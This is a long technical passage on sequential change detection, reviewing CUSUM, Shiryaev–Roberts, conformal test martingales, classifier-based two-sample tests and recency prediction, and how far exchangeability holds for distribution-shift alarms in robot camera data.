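CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts are two older procedures that prevent losses during a long quiet period from delaying an alarm. Statisticians devised them for known distributions before and after the change, but both also work with a conformal test martingale. CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", raises an alarm when the capital has grown by a factor of c since any earlier moment, so losses before that moment don't matter. With c = 10,000 and the ε = 0.5 power bet, six p-values of 0.01 in a row set off the alarm, even after 1,000 quiet runs.

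In the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, a new gambler joins before every reading with a capital of 1, and the alarm sounds when the gamblers' total capital, R, reaches c. If the betting function f is fixed, the monitor needs to store only R. At each reading, it adds 1 to R and multiplies the result by f(p), where p is the reading's p-value.

Unlike Ville's inequality, the guarantee for these procedures concerns the *average run length*, which is the expected number of readings before a false alarm when nothing shifts. For both procedures it is at least c. Vovk proves this from the Shiryaev–Roberts total. Each gambler's expected capital stays at 1, so the expected total after n readings is n. By the same fairness argument, the expected total when the alarm sounds equals the expected number of readings until then. That total is at least c, so the expected number of readings is too. The bound also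 holds for CUSUM, which never sounds earlier than Shiryaev–Roberts with the same c, because it uses only the largest growth factor while Shiryaev–Roberts adds them all up.

A limit on the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm is much stricter than a minimum average run length. With a 1% limit, there is at least a 99% chance that the monitor never raises a false alarm, so its average run length is infinite. A monitor with a finite average run length is certain to raise one eventually. The right guarantee depends on how disruptive an alarm is. If a fleet makes 50 trips a day and the monitor takes one reading per trip, an average run length of 10,000 means at most about one false alarm every 200 days. That may be acceptable if someone only has to look at some images, but less so if each alarm grounds the fleet.

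A long average run length can also hide frequent early false alarms. A monitor that raises an alarm at the first reading half the time and otherwise waits for 20,000 readings has an average run length of about 10,000. The Shiryaev–Roberts total rules this out. It is an *e-detector*, a non-negative statistic whose expected value, whenever one stops, is no more than the expected number of readings so far. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas show that for their e-detectors, the probability of a false alarm within the first m readings is at most m/c. With c = 10,000, the probability of a false alarm in the first 100 readings is at most 1%.

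### Delays on wine data

Vovk and colleagues compared the procedures on chemical measurements of wine. Each stream began with 1,000 white wines, followed by 1,000 red ones. They used the Simple Jumper betting scheme and set the alarm thresholds at 100 for the plain martingale, 10,000 for CUSUM and 1,000,000 for Shiryaev–Roberts. The table shows the median number of red wines needed to trigger an alarm over 1,000 simulations.

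| Nonconformity score | Plain martingale | CUSUM | Shiryaev–Roberts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest training wine | 29 | 29 | 27 |
| Signed error of a neural network that predicts quality | 55 | 55 | 51 |
| Absolute error of the same network | 88 | 88 | 81 |
| Absolute error of a support vector regression | 720 | 721 | 562 |

Restarting made almost no difference here, because the 1,000 quiet readings had barely set back the Simple Jumper and the restarted procedures had higher thresholds to reach. The choice of score mattered far more. The best score detected the change about 25 times as fast as the worst, and it did not use the quality ratings, which is encouraging for a robot that never learns its outcomes.

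In related experiments on the same data, the capital sometimes stopped growing long after the change. In one, the red wines began after about 1,100 readings and the capital stopped growing at around reading 2,000. By then red wines made up nearly half of the comparison set and no longer looked unusual.

### How fast could any monitor be?

Until recently, most work on conformal test martingales proved that false alarms were rare but measured detection speed only in experiments. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas give a theory of the delay in detecting a change. They assume that all readings are independent, with the first T drawn from one distribution, P0, and all later ones from another, P1. The monitor is not given P0, P1 or T.

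The limit on how fast evidence can grow depends on the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL, of P1 from P0. This is the average, over readings from P1, of ln(P1(x)/P0(x)), where the fraction is how many times more probable the reading x is under P1 than under P0. For example, if glare affects 10% of images before the change and 50% after it, the divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9), or about 0.51. A gambler who knew both distributions could increase the logarithm of the capital by 0.51 per image on average, which is the highest rate possible. At that rate, multiplying the capital by 100 would take about nine images.

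Bhattacharyya and Ramdas begin by showing how slow the existing methods can be. In one example, the scores are uniform between 0 and 1 before the change and tend to be somewhat higher after it. The betting function exactly matches the new distribution, so it would be hard to improve on. Even so, if no false alarm has occurred by the time of the change, the delay is almost certain to be at least about 9% of T when T is large.

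The logarithm of the capital falls by about 0.041 per quiet reading, and no single reading can raise it by more than about 0.459. Recovering from T quiet readings therefore takes at least about 0.09T readings. The real delay should be much longer, because the average gain right after the change is only about 0.041. At that rate, recovery would take about T readings, and the gains shrink as changed readings join the comparison set.

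CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts can also be slow if the gambler splits the capital between several bets. In another example, the gambler uses one account for exactly the right bet and a second for a weaker bet in the wrong direction. Both accounts lose money in the quiet period, but the first loses it faster because its bets are bolder. After 1,000 quiet readings, the first account typically holds about 4 × 10^−14 of what the second holds. CUSUM tracks the growth of the total, and nearly all of that is now in the second account, so it can't detect the shift until the first account has caught up.

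The delay is again proportional to T, the time of the change. In this example T is the square root of the guaranteed average run length, so the delay grows as that square root, while the best possible delay grows only as the logarithm of the average run length.

These examples show what can happen with particular bets, and some of them are little help in judging the restarts. One combines CUSUM with a single bet on high p-values, but the change moves the p-values towards the middle, so the gambler keeps losing money after the change and would do so under any restart scheme. The Simple Jumper also has some protection against the two-account problem, because it shares out 1% of the capital before every reading, so each account starts every bet with at least 1/300 of the total.

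### Weighted restarts

As a remedy, Bhattacharyya and Ramdas propose restarting the whole set of bets at every reading. A new gambler joins before reading k with a stake of w_k and divides it among the bets in fixed proportions, regardless of how the bets have done so far. The monitor adds up the capital of all the gamblers, or takes the largest, and raises an alarm when the result reaches a threshold.

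If the gamblers' stakes add up to at most 1, together they have no more to bet than a single gambler who starts with 1, so an alarm threshold of 1/α keeps the probability of ever raising a false alarm to at most α. If every stake is 1, a threshold of γ guarantees an average run length of at least γ. With stakes of 1 and a single fixed betting function, the two versions are essentially CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts, so the improvement for average run length comes from restarting the division among several bets.

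The same reasoning gives the detection delays. The gambler who joins right after the change has no old losses and sees only changed readings. When the stakes add up to 1, those at time T can be at most roughly 1/T, so this gambler's capital must grow by a factor of about T/α. For fixed α and large T, that takes about (log T)/KL readings. When every stake is 1, the capital must grow by a factor of γ, which takes about (log γ)/KL readings. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that their method achieves both delays and that, for late changes, no method with the same guarantees can do better to first order. For average run length, the comparison covers only methods that also limit early false alarms.

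The proofs are for a version that learns which p-values have become common. It divides the stream into short blocks, makes a histogram of the p-values in one block, and remaps the p-values in the next block so that the values that were most common become the highest. The gamblers then only need to bet on high values. The histogram uses only earlier p-values and no images, so the remapped p-values are still uniform when nothing has changed.

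Reducing each reading to a score can lower the divergence but never raise it. If an autoencoder reconstructs foggy and clear images equally well, its scores have the same distribution before and after the fog comes in, so their divergence is zero and no betting scheme can detect the fog from them. The optimality proof avoids this loss with a score that gives every possible reading its own number. Such a score exists in theory, but for camera images the numbers would be so arbitrary that a histogram of them would probably need an enormous amount of data to be useful.

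### What the simulations show

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas simulate a simpler version that does not learn the score, and compare it with an ordinary martingale that uses the same bet. The readings are single numbers from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, whose mean jumps from 0 to 1.2 at time T. Each stream continues until time 6T, and the probability of ever raising a false alarm is limited to 5%. The table gives the results for 50 streams at each T.

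| Change after T readings | Detected by ordinary martingale | Detected with restarts | Median delay with restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0% | 28% | Not detected by 6T |
| 500 | 0% | 68% | 37.5 |
| 1,000 | 0% | 86% | 37 |
| 1,500 | 0% | 94% | 38.5 |
| 2,000 | 0% | 100% | 34.5 |

Restarts clearly help, and with them the delay barely changes as T grows. But the comparison puts the ordinary martingale at a disadvantage, because both methods use a power bet with ε = 0.15. This bet lowers the logarithm of the capital by about 1.05 per quiet reading, more than five times the loss with ε = 0.5. With a milder bet, the ordinary martingale would have had far less lost capital to recover, although its delay would still have grown with T.

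The delays are also longer than log T/KL suggests. The divergence here is 1.2²/2, or 0.72, so for T = 1,000 the formula gives fewer than ten readings. It leaves out the false-alarm limit and the exact size of the stakes because they matter less as T grows. With those included, even a perfect bet would need about 18 readings, and the bet in the simulation needed 37. In 1,000 streams of 2,000 readings without a change, the restarted method raised only one false alarm, while the limit would have allowed about fifty.

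The 28% detection rate at T = 250 is probably the most important number for robots with little normal data. If the monitor doesn't detect the change within the first few dozen readings, changed readings start to fill the comparison set and detection becomes less likely. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that no method can avoid this problem entirely. If evening light arrives after ten readings, only the first ten readings distinguish the stream from one that had evening light all along, however long the monitor waits. When every reading possible after the change was also possible before it, even a large change has some chance of never being detected.

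Computation could also be a problem. The full learning method updates about half a million numbers at the 1,000th reading and about 2.6 billion at the 72,000th, which is an hour in at 20 readings a second. A fixed handful of bets needs much less computation, because the monitor keeps one running total per bet and, at each reading, adds the new stake and multiplies by the payout. Hennhöfer and colleagues include a restarted martingale in nonconform, along with CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts alarms, so engineers don't have to write these methods from scratch.

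The false-alarm guarantees require only that the readings before the change be exchangeable, but the delay results also assume independent readings and a single, abrupt change. Dusk on the runway doesn't fit the assumption of an abrupt change because it arrives gradually, and the first images after five o'clock have close to zero divergence from the morning images.

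## Can a trained classifier find a shift sooner?

A conformal test martingale can detect only shifts that affect its nonconformity score, and engineers usually choose that score without knowing what will change. A *classifier*, a program that learns from examples to sort inputs into classes, can learn the relevant difference when engineers train it to tell old images from new ones. If nothing has shifted, no classifier can do this better than chance, so accuracy well above chance is evidence of a shift.

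### Comparing two batches

Suppose the engineers have 800 images, each from a different run, half of them old and half new. They train a classifier to tell old from new on 400 of them, split evenly, and count its correct answers on the other 400. Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman (2016) point out in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing* that comparing a classifier's accuracy with random guessing is implicitly a *two-sample test*, a test of whether two sets of data come from the same distribution.

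If nothing has shifted, the classifier's accuracy on n held-out images roughly follows a normal distribution with mean 1/2 and variance 1/(4n), as *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) notes. For 400 images the standard deviation is 2.5 percentage points, so an accuracy above 56% would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The engineers have to measure accuracy on held-out images because a large network can memorise its training images and label them all correctly even without a shift.

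Ramdas and colleagues examined an idealised case in which two normal distributions may differ only in their means and the classifier is a simple linear one. In that case, training a classifier to sort single images needs at most a constant factor more data than the best possible test of whether two sets differ, even though sorting looks like the harder problem. For more complicated data, the evidence is experimental. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2023), in *Sequential Predictive Two-Sample and Independence Testing*, credit *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) with showing that classifier tests often outperform the best alternatives, including kernel tests.

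### The kernel test

A *kernel two-sample test* does not need to train a classifier. A kernel k is a function that rates how similar two readings are. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, measure the difference between an old distribution p and a new distribution q by the *maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD. This is the largest difference between a function's average under p and its average under q, for any function in a chosen class of smooth functions. For the class that belongs to the kernel k, its square is

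MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] − 2E[k(x, y)] + E[k(y, y′)],

where x and x′ are independent readings from p, y and y′ are independent readings from q, and E stands for the expected value. The formula compares the similarity within each set with the similarity between the sets.

For example, suppose again that glare affects 10% of old images and 50% of new ones, and let k be 1 if two images both have glare or both lack it, and 0 otherwise. Two old images match with probability 0.82. Two new images match with probability 0.5, and so do an old image and a new one. MMD² is then 0.82 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.32. Without a shift it would be zero.

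The test estimates the expected values by averaging over all pairs of readings, so the computing time grows with the square of the sample size. Gretton and colleagues give two alarm thresholds that are valid for any distribution, and a third that detects more shifts but relies on a large-sample approximation.

With some kernels, including the widely used Gaussian one, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. A large enough sample will therefore reveal any shift, but for camera images that sample may have to be very large. Podkopaev and Ramdas note that kernel tests lose power when readings contain many numbers, and that kernels for images are hard to choose. For instance, a kernel that compares images pixel by pixel may respond more to a plane standing a metre further left than to fading light.

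### Repeating the test on a stream

Both tests limit false alarms for a single sample whose size the engineers chose in advance, but a fleet of robots sends new images every day. If the engineers run a 1% test on a fresh batch each day, false alarms add up as they do when a monitor tests every frame, and the chance of at least one in 100 days is about 63%. If they instead add every image to one growing sample and retest it each time against the same threshold in standard deviations, a false alarm is certain eventually, because chance fluctuations will at some point exceed any such threshold.

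Shekhar and Ramdas (2021), in *Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting*, observe that a fixed sample size also wastes data when the difference is obvious and may be too small to detect a subtle one. They instead use a test martingale, which allows testing to stop at any time.

### Guessing which image is newer

Luo and colleagues apply the same idea to robots with a classifier that guesses which of two images is more recent. Their method, recency prediction, works as follows:

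1. Before deployment, set aside some old images, and use others to train a neural network to guess which image in a pair is newer.
2. After each new run, pick one random image from it and pair it with one of the images set aside.
3. Let the network guess which of the two is newer.
4. Multiply the gambler's capital by about 1.46 if the guess is right and by about 0.54 if it is wrong.
5. Tell the network the right answer and update it, which takes less than two seconds on a laptop.
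6. Raise an alarm if the capital reaches 100.

The two factors come from the formula for the capital, which is e^k divided by ((1 + e)/2)^n after n runs with k right guesses. Since (1 + e)/2 is about 1.859, a right guess multiplies the capital by e/1.859 and a wrong one by 1/1.859. These factors average 1, so the bet is fair if the network's guesses are no better than chance, and Ville's inequality then limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%. The rule is equivalent to betting about 46% of the capital at even odds on every guess.

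With these stakes, no alarm can come before run 13, because twelve right guesses in a row bring the capital to about 95 and a thirteenth brings it to about 140. One wrong guess moves the earliest alarm to run 15, two to run 18, and three to run 21.

Much of this delay comes from using pairs. Even a gambler who staked everything on each guess could only double the capital with each right guess, and would need seven right guesses to pass 100. Hiding the new image among nine old ones would allow a tenfold payout for a right guess, but it would use up the old images nine times as fast.

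The fixed stake also makes the monitor insensitive to subtle shifts. If the network is right with probability a, the logarithm of the capital changes on average by a − 0.62 per run, so the capital grows steadily only if the network is right more than 62% of the time. At 70% accuracy, an alarm takes roughly 58 runs. At 60%, the capital shrinks even though the network does better than chance.

### Results on the runway

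In the main experiment, the old images came from simulated taxiing between 8 am and 5 pm. The monitor then received one image from each of up to 361 evening trips, in order of time. In these recordings, the plane was steered by a controller that knew its true position. Otherwise, the monitor might have detected only that the plane had left the runway and hangars filled the frame.

Luo and colleagues compared recency prediction with two conformal test martingales based on the work of Vovk and colleagues. Both martingales score an image by its distance from the nearest old image, but one measures distance between the images themselves and the other between features from a pretrained neural network. All three methods raise an alarm when their capital reaches 100. The table shows the results of 100 evening trials and 300 trials with no shift.

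| Method | Average runs until alarm | Average time of alarm | Shifts missed | False alarms in 300 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recency prediction | 14.45 | 5:12 pm | 0% | 2 |
| Conformal martingale on images | 161.18 | 7:25 pm | 34% | 2 |
| Conformal martingale on network features | 37.44 | 5:30 pm | 1% | 1 |

Recency prediction gave 68 minutes' warning on average before the failures that began at about 6:20 pm, while the martingale on raw images usually raised the alarm too late. The three false-alarm counts are consistent with the 1% limit. For recency prediction, fair coin tosses would produce a false alarm in roughly 0.8% of trials, or two to three in 300.

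An average of 14.45 runs is close to the minimum of 13, so in most trials the network must have made at most one mistake, counting from the first evening image. It had seen too few evening images to learn from them, so it probably learned what a later hour looks like from training on pairs from the morning and afternoon. If so, dusk is an especially favourable case for recency prediction, because the shift continues a trend in the training data.

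A camera knocked slightly askew is a better test of learning during deployment, since the old images contain no information about the new angle. The alarm took 21.8 runs on average in this test, which corresponds to three or four wrong guesses. The method detected all 100 such shifts and raised no false alarms in 100 trials with the camera straight.

The evening trials all drew on the same simulated trips, so they show how much the result depends on random choices, such as which images to set aside, but show little about how it would vary from one evening to another. The 68 minutes also depend on traffic, because the simulation has a trip about every 50 seconds. A fleet that taxied less often than once every six minutes could not complete 13 runs between 5 pm and the first failures, and so would get no warning in time. Luo and colleagues accept that their method is mainly useful for shifts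 that are slow relative to the number of robots collecting data.

### A docking robot and damaged photographs

Luo and colleagues also tested the method on a real robot that floats almost without friction on a granite table and imitates a spacecraft using a camera to dock. A run counted as successful if the robot got within 10 cm of its goal position in each direction within 20 seconds. After 30 normal runs, they added one white strip to the docking target after every run to simulate paint chipping off with each docking.

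Recency prediction raised an alarm at run 21, and the robot first failed at run 30. Neither conformal martingale had raised an alarm by then. The nine runs of warning are encouraging, but the result comes from a single sequence with one kind of damage.

Luo and colleagues tested a wider range of shifts by applying 15 kinds of damage, such as blur, fog and noise, to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs. Recency prediction was the fastest method for 13 of them on CIFAR-100 but for only 9 on CIFAR-10. It detected every shift, while the conformal methods sometimes missed most of them.

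Its worst result was on JPEG compression, which leaves faint traces in such small images. On CIFAR-10 it needed 316 images on average to detect the compression, compared with 36 for the martingale on network features. A detector using pretrained features that already respond to a change can be faster than a small network that has to learn to detect it from a stream of pairs.

In all these experiments, the shift began as soon as the gambler started betting. A robot may work normally for months before a shift, and the gambler's capital typically falls by about 11% with each run without one. After 100 such runs, an alarm would take 44 correct guesses in a row instead of 13. The restarts that Bhattacharyya and Ramdas use for conformal martingales would also help, provided that each bet is fair.

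### A gap in the proof

Luo and colleagues' proof of the false-alarm limit has a gap. (The counterexample and repair that follow are this reference's own analysis, not a published correction.) In their first lemma, they show that if the runs are exchangeable, each guess has a 1/2 probability of being right, whatever the classifier. In their second, they assume an exchangeable sequence of such guesses and conclude that the capital is a martingale, but exchangeability and even odds are not enough to guarantee this.

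Suppose a single coin toss decides whether all the guesses are right or all are wrong. Each guess is right with probability 1/2, and reordering the guesses changes nothing, so they are exchangeable. But the capital passes 100 at run 13 with probability 1/2, which breaks the guarantee of at most 1%. After one right guess, the gambler knows that the next will also be right, so the next bet is not fair.

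Ville's inequality requires each guess to have a 1/2 probability of being right *given everything that the network has seen so far*. The method can meet this condition if every pair contains an old image that it has never used before, so that the network has seen neither image. If all the runs are exchangeable, swapping the two images leaves the probability of the whole record unchanged. The network is therefore equally likely to be right or wrong about the pair, whatever it has learned from earlier pairs, as long as the order in which it receives the two images doesn't reveal which one is old. The guesses then behave exactly like independent tosses of a fair coin, and the 1% limit holds.

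Shekhar and Ramdas state a similar condition for their test. The two readings in a pair may depend on each other, as long as different pairs are independent and, when there is no shift, swapping the readings within a pair would not change their joint distribution.

Reusing old images breaks the condition. If the monitor paired every new image with the same old one, the network could learn to recognise the old image after a few updates and pick the other, so it would be right every time even though nothing had shifted. Drawing old images at random from a pool, with replacement, causes a milder form of the same problem.

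Luo and colleagues set aside 213 images to pair with the evening ones in the runway experiment. A fleet that makes 50 trips a day and uses one new image per trip would run out in just over four days. The docking robot had only 30 normal runs, so at one image per run, using a new image for each of the first 21 pairs would have left nine for training.

The use of fresh images is also why this gambler may learn from the images themselves, while a conformal gambler may use only past p-values. In recency prediction, the gambler bets on which of two images is the new one, not on what the next image will look like. Symmetry makes that bet fair whatever the images show.

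### Choosing the stakes

Shekhar and Ramdas let the gambler learn both what to bet on and how much to stake. For each pair of an old reading x and a new reading y, the capital is multiplied by 1 + λ(g(x) − g(y)), where g is a function with values between −1/2 and 1/2 and λ sets the size of the stake. The gambler chooses g and λ using only earlier pairs. If nothing has shifted, g(x) and g(y) have the same expected value, so the bet is fair. In the kernel version, g approximates the function for which the old and new averages differ most.

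Podkopaev and Ramdas replace the kernel with a classifier that keeps learning, and report better results than with kernel bets on structured data such as images. Their gambler sees one reading at a time, equally likely to be old or new. The stake starts at zero, adapts to the classifier's record and never exceeds half the capital. This rule has the same minimum delay as recency prediction, 13 readings for a threshold of 100, but doesn't commit the gambler to large bets on a weak classifier. If the classifier is right 60% of the time, the best constant stake is 20% of the capital, and reaching the threshold takes about 229 readings. Luo and colleagues' stake of 46% would typically lose money on the same guesses.

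The payout can also depend on how confident the classifier is. Suppose it classifies one image in five with certainty and is right half the time on the rest, for 60% accuracy overall. A gambler who stakes half the capital on each image classified with certainty and nothing on the others reaches 100 after about 57 readings, four times as fast as with equal stakes. Overconfidence slows the capital's growth, so Podkopaev and Ramdas warn against training the classifier just to make its outputs as extreme as possible.

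*Classifier-Based Nonparametric Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) averages the capital over a range of stakes instead of choosing one. *Optimistic Interior Point Methods for Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* (2025) proposes another way to set the stakes, and lists applications of betting tests that include monitoring shifts for models that adapt while in use. *Matched-Pair Experimental Design with Active Learning* (2025) uses Podkopaev and Ramdas's test to decide whether a treatment works.

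Shekhar and Ramdas also extend their test to pairs of streams whose distributions change over time, which could help with a fleet at dusk. If two aircraft taxi down the same runway at about the same time, the light fades for both cameras, so a gambler who bets on the difference between their images gains nothing from the sunset. The gambler could still win money if one of the lenses were smeared.

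## What does exchangeability demand of robot data, and what is left when it fails?

The conformal and betting tests limit false alarms only if normal readings are exchangeable, or at least if swapping an old reading with a new one changes nothing. A working robot's raw sensor stream almost never meets either condition, even on a day when nothing has shifted. There are several reasons:

- Neighbouring frames resemble each other. At 20 images a second each frame is nearly a copy of the last, so a shuffled video is a sequence that no camera would record.
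- The robot's actions determine what it sees next. A plane that drifts left will see more of the runway's left edge for several seconds.
- An alarm changes the data that follow it. If the robot brakes, the next images come from a robot that is slowing down.
- Calibration runs often share a day or a site, and with it the weather, the lighting and the dirt on the lens.
- Engineers retrain the robot's networks. A new network gives the same image a different score, so the old calibration scores no longer serve as a yardstick. Rescoring the calibration images helps only if the engineers did not retrain on them.

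When calibration runs share days, a monitor's false-alarm rate can far exceed its threshold. Suppose engineers record 99 calibration runs over ten mornings, and each morning's weather determines how odd its images look. The next run takes place on an eleventh morning, which has a 1/11 chance of being the oddest of the eleven. If it is the oddest, the new run scores higher than all 99 calibration runs and triggers a monitor with a threshold of 0.01. The false-alarm rate is therefore about 9%. If all 99 runs came from one morning and the next run from another, the rate would be 50%.

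*Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (Huang, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives further reasons why robot data are not exchangeable, including nightfall and worn sensors. Those are real distribution shifts that a monitor should react to, but a test of exchangeability also reacts to the nuisances in the list.

### One brightness level, 600 frames

Suppose a delivery robot films 600 frames while crossing a courtyard in 30 seconds. Cloud cover sets a single brightness level for the whole trip. Across trips, this level follows the same distribution all year, so there is no distribution shift. The nonconformity score is how dark a frame is, and the calibration set has one frame from each of 999 earlier trips.

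Each frame's p-value is valid on its own, but all 600 frames are equally dark, so they all have the same p-value.

The power bet with ε = 0.5 increases the capital whenever p is below 0.25, so the capital grows with every frame on any trip that is darker than three quarters of the others. If p is 0.1, the capital passes 100 at the eleventh frame, about half a second into the trip. It reaches 100 within 600 frames whenever p is below about 0.246, so the monitor raises an alarm on about a quarter of normal trips, well above the promised limit of 1%.

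More flexible bets make this worse. The Simple Jumper, which bets on both high and low p-values, would raise an alarm on more than 95% of normal trips, because it gains whenever a p-value not close to 0.5 keeps repeating. Adding each new frame to the comparison set hardly helps, because eleven extra frames among a thousand barely change the ranks.

Strictly speaking, the martingale's alarm is correct. The martingale tests whether the calibration frames and the new frames form one exchangeable sequence, and they do not. The first 999 frames all differ in brightness and the last 600 are identical, whereas a random reordering would scatter the identical frames among the others. But the alarm is worthless as evidence of a distribution shift, because the 600 identical frames amount to one observation, that today is rather dark, counted 600 times.

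A plain threshold would have worked much better, because an alarm at p ≤ 0.01 would sound on only 1% of trips, though on all 600 frames of each. Dependence between frames is therefore most dangerous to methods that multiply evidence. Real video lies somewhere between this example and independent frames, because the view changes during a trip even if the light does not.

### A larger unit

The first remedy is to find an exchangeable unit of data and count each unit once. In the courtyard, trips are exchangeable but frames are not. The monitor can take one random frame from each trip, as Luo and colleagues do on the runway, and bet once per trip. It can also give each trip a single score, such as the darkness of its darkest frame, and compare that with the scores of earlier trips.

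Treating each trip as one observation reduces the 59,400 frames to 99 observations, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.01. Using one frame per trip also gives no protection during the trip, and scoring the whole trip requires a rule for raising an alarm before the trip ends.

Sometimes even the run is too small a unit to treat as exchangeable, because the robot's behaviour changes from one run to the next. *Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024) describes how calibration can cause this. Suppose engineers record runs, measure how badly a vision network misplaces obstacles, and add a safety margin to its output. The robot then plans around larger obstacles, so it takes different paths and sees the obstacles from angles that the recorded runs did not include. The margin may be wrong for those angles.

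Their solution is to treat a whole environment as the unit. A legged robot has to cross a room without hitting chairs, using a pretrained network that draws a box around each chair it detects. The calibration works as follows:

1. Build 400 simulated rooms, each 8 metres square with one to five chairs.
2. In each room, run the network from 2,000 fixed positions, the same ones that the path planner uses.
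3. Find the smallest margin that makes the boxes enclose every visible chair from *all* 2,000 positions. This is the room's nonconformity score.
4. Choose a margin that would have been enough in most of the rooms, and add it to every box from then on.

If a new room comes from the same distribution, the margin will probably be large enough there from every position at once, whichever path the planner chooses. This also lets the robot combine its views. A chair that lies inside the box drawn from each position also lies inside the overlap of those boxes, so the robot can discard the space outside it, and the blocked area shrinks as the robot walks.

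The chosen limit was a 15% chance of missing part of a chair anywhere in a room, with 99% confidence that the 400 calibration rooms were not an unusually favourable sample. Reaching that confidence with 400 rooms means calibrating to roughly 11% instead of 15%. The resulting margin was about three quarters of a metre. A rival method that averaged over positions as well as rooms gave a margin of only 2 to 5 centimetres.

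In 100 new simulated rooms, the method based on the worst position had no missed chairs and no collisions, while the averaging method missed part of a chair in 54 rooms and collided in 14. Dixit and colleagues then changed the planner to put more weight on reaching the goal quickly. Misses rose to 2% for their worst-position method and to 64% for the averaging method. The averaging method's collisions fell from 14% to 2%, although the paper says such changes lead to more collisions for that method. Collisions can fall while misses rise because a missed chair causes a collision only if the robot walks into it.

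They also tested a real robot in 30 arrangements of four to eight chairs. It stayed safe in 90% of trials, against a guarantee of 85%, while the averaging method collided in half of them. Thirty trials are too few to confirm the guarantee, since a robot that was safe only 80% of the time would do at least as well in about one of every eight sets of 30 trials. The real rooms also had more chairs than the simulated rooms used for calibration, so the two were not exchangeable. The result does suggest that the large margin tolerates some shift.

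Allowing for the worst case was cautious, since the miss rate was 0 to 2% and the limit was 15%. In a passage 1.8 metres wide, the margin left the robot about 0.4 metres to walk through. Retraining the network on some of the rooms could reduce the margin, but those rooms could not then be used for calibration. With 200 rooms for each purpose, the margin fell to 0.64 metres and the robot reached its goal in 94% of tests. With 300 for training and 100 for calibration, the margin rose to 0.93 metres and the success rate fell to 76%.

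### Weights for a known shift

Choosing a larger unit does not help if the new environments differ from the old ones in an expected and harmless way. Suppose the share of runway images with glare rises from 10% to 50% every summer, and the engineers want a monitor that ignores the increase. Such a change in the inputs is called *covariate shift* if the relation between inputs and correct outputs stays the same.

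For this case, Tibshirani and colleagues devised a weighted form of conformal prediction in 2019. It weights each calibration reading by its *likelihood ratio*, the probability of its input under the new distribution divided by its probability under the old one. An image with glare has a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5, and a clear image 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56.

Suppose the nonconformity score is the error in TaxiNet's estimate of the distance from the centre line, which tends to be larger in glare. The calibration set has 10 images with glare and 90 without. A new image with glare arrives, and three calibration images, all with glare, have errors at least as large as its own. The ordinary p-value is 4/101, or about 0.04. In the weighted version, those three images and the new one have a combined weight of 20 out of a total of 105, so the p-value is about 0.19, and the error is not unusual for a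 summer image.

The weights also make the calibration set effectively smaller. Even if the new image had the largest error, its weighted p-value would be 5/105, or about 0.05, so a monitor with a threshold of 0.01 could never raise an alarm about an image with glare.

The method needs the true likelihood ratio or a good estimate of it. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) point out in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* that a wrong ratio removes the guarantee even if nothing has shifted. For camera images, the ratio has to come from a classifier trained to separate old images from new ones, and nobody can check directly whether its probabilities are right.

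*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the estimated likelihood ratio accounts for the whole change by feeding weighted p-values into a test martingale. The system runs two martingales in parallel. One monitors only the inputs, and when its value passes a threshold, the system starts to estimate the likelihood ratio. The other compares the model's outputs with true labels and uses the weights once they are available.

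An alarm from the labelled martingale alone suggests that the relation between inputs and labels has changed. If both martingales react, the inputs have probably changed too much for the weights to correct. If only the input martingale reacts, the system treats the shift as benign.

In one test on medical-expenditure records, the inputs changed after 500 of 3,000 readings without increasing the model's errors. The ordinary martingale raised an alarm, but the weighted one did not. Prinster and colleagues also tested brightened CIFAR-10 photographs. When the brightening was mildest and more than half of the photographs were left unchanged, only the ordinary martingale raised an alarm. When the brightening was strongest and 30% were left unchanged, both did.

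The weighted martingale detected harmful changes in the relation between inputs and labels more than three times as fast as Podkopaev and Ramdas's method for tracking a model's risk. On the medical data, for example, its average delay was 116 readings, compared with 537 for risk tracking. The ordinary martingale was just as fast, so the weights did not cause the gain. A martingale may also react to any change in the scores, whereas risk tracking requires evidence that the error rate has risen.

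WATCH would be hard to use on unlabeled robot data. If the score used only inputs and the weights were exactly right, weighting would make the p-values uniform again after the shift, so the monitor would not detect it. Weighting makes sense only when the monitor also uses something besides the inputs.

Weighting does not repair the courtyard example either. The first four versions of Prinster and colleagues' paper stated that weighted p-values are independent whenever the weights are correct. After a counterexample with three observations showed that this theorem was false, the fifth version added a condition called *bag sufficiency*, which allows each new reading to depend on which readings came before it, but not on their order. Video breaks this condition because a frame resembles the one just before it far more than one from a minute earlier. Prinster and colleagues note that their experiments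 are unaffected because those experiments assume independent readings.

### A bound for small departures

Barber and colleagues use the *total variation distance* to analyze how much the ordinary conformal guarantee weakens when the data are not quite exchangeable. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities of the same event under two distributions. For example, if the share of images with glare rises from 10% to 50% and nothing else changes, the distance is 0.4.

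Take n calibration readings and one new reading, and let d_i be the total variation distance between the distribution of this whole sequence and that of the same sequence after the i-th reading and the new one change places. Give each calibration reading a fixed weight w_i between 0 and 1. The false-alarm rate of a conformal test with threshold τ is then at most

τ + (w_1d_1 + … + w_nd_n)/(1 + w_1 + … + w_n).

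If the data are exchangeable, every d_i is zero and the usual bound holds for any weights. If the readings are independent but their distribution drifts, d_i is at most twice the distance between the distribution of the i-th reading and that of the new reading.

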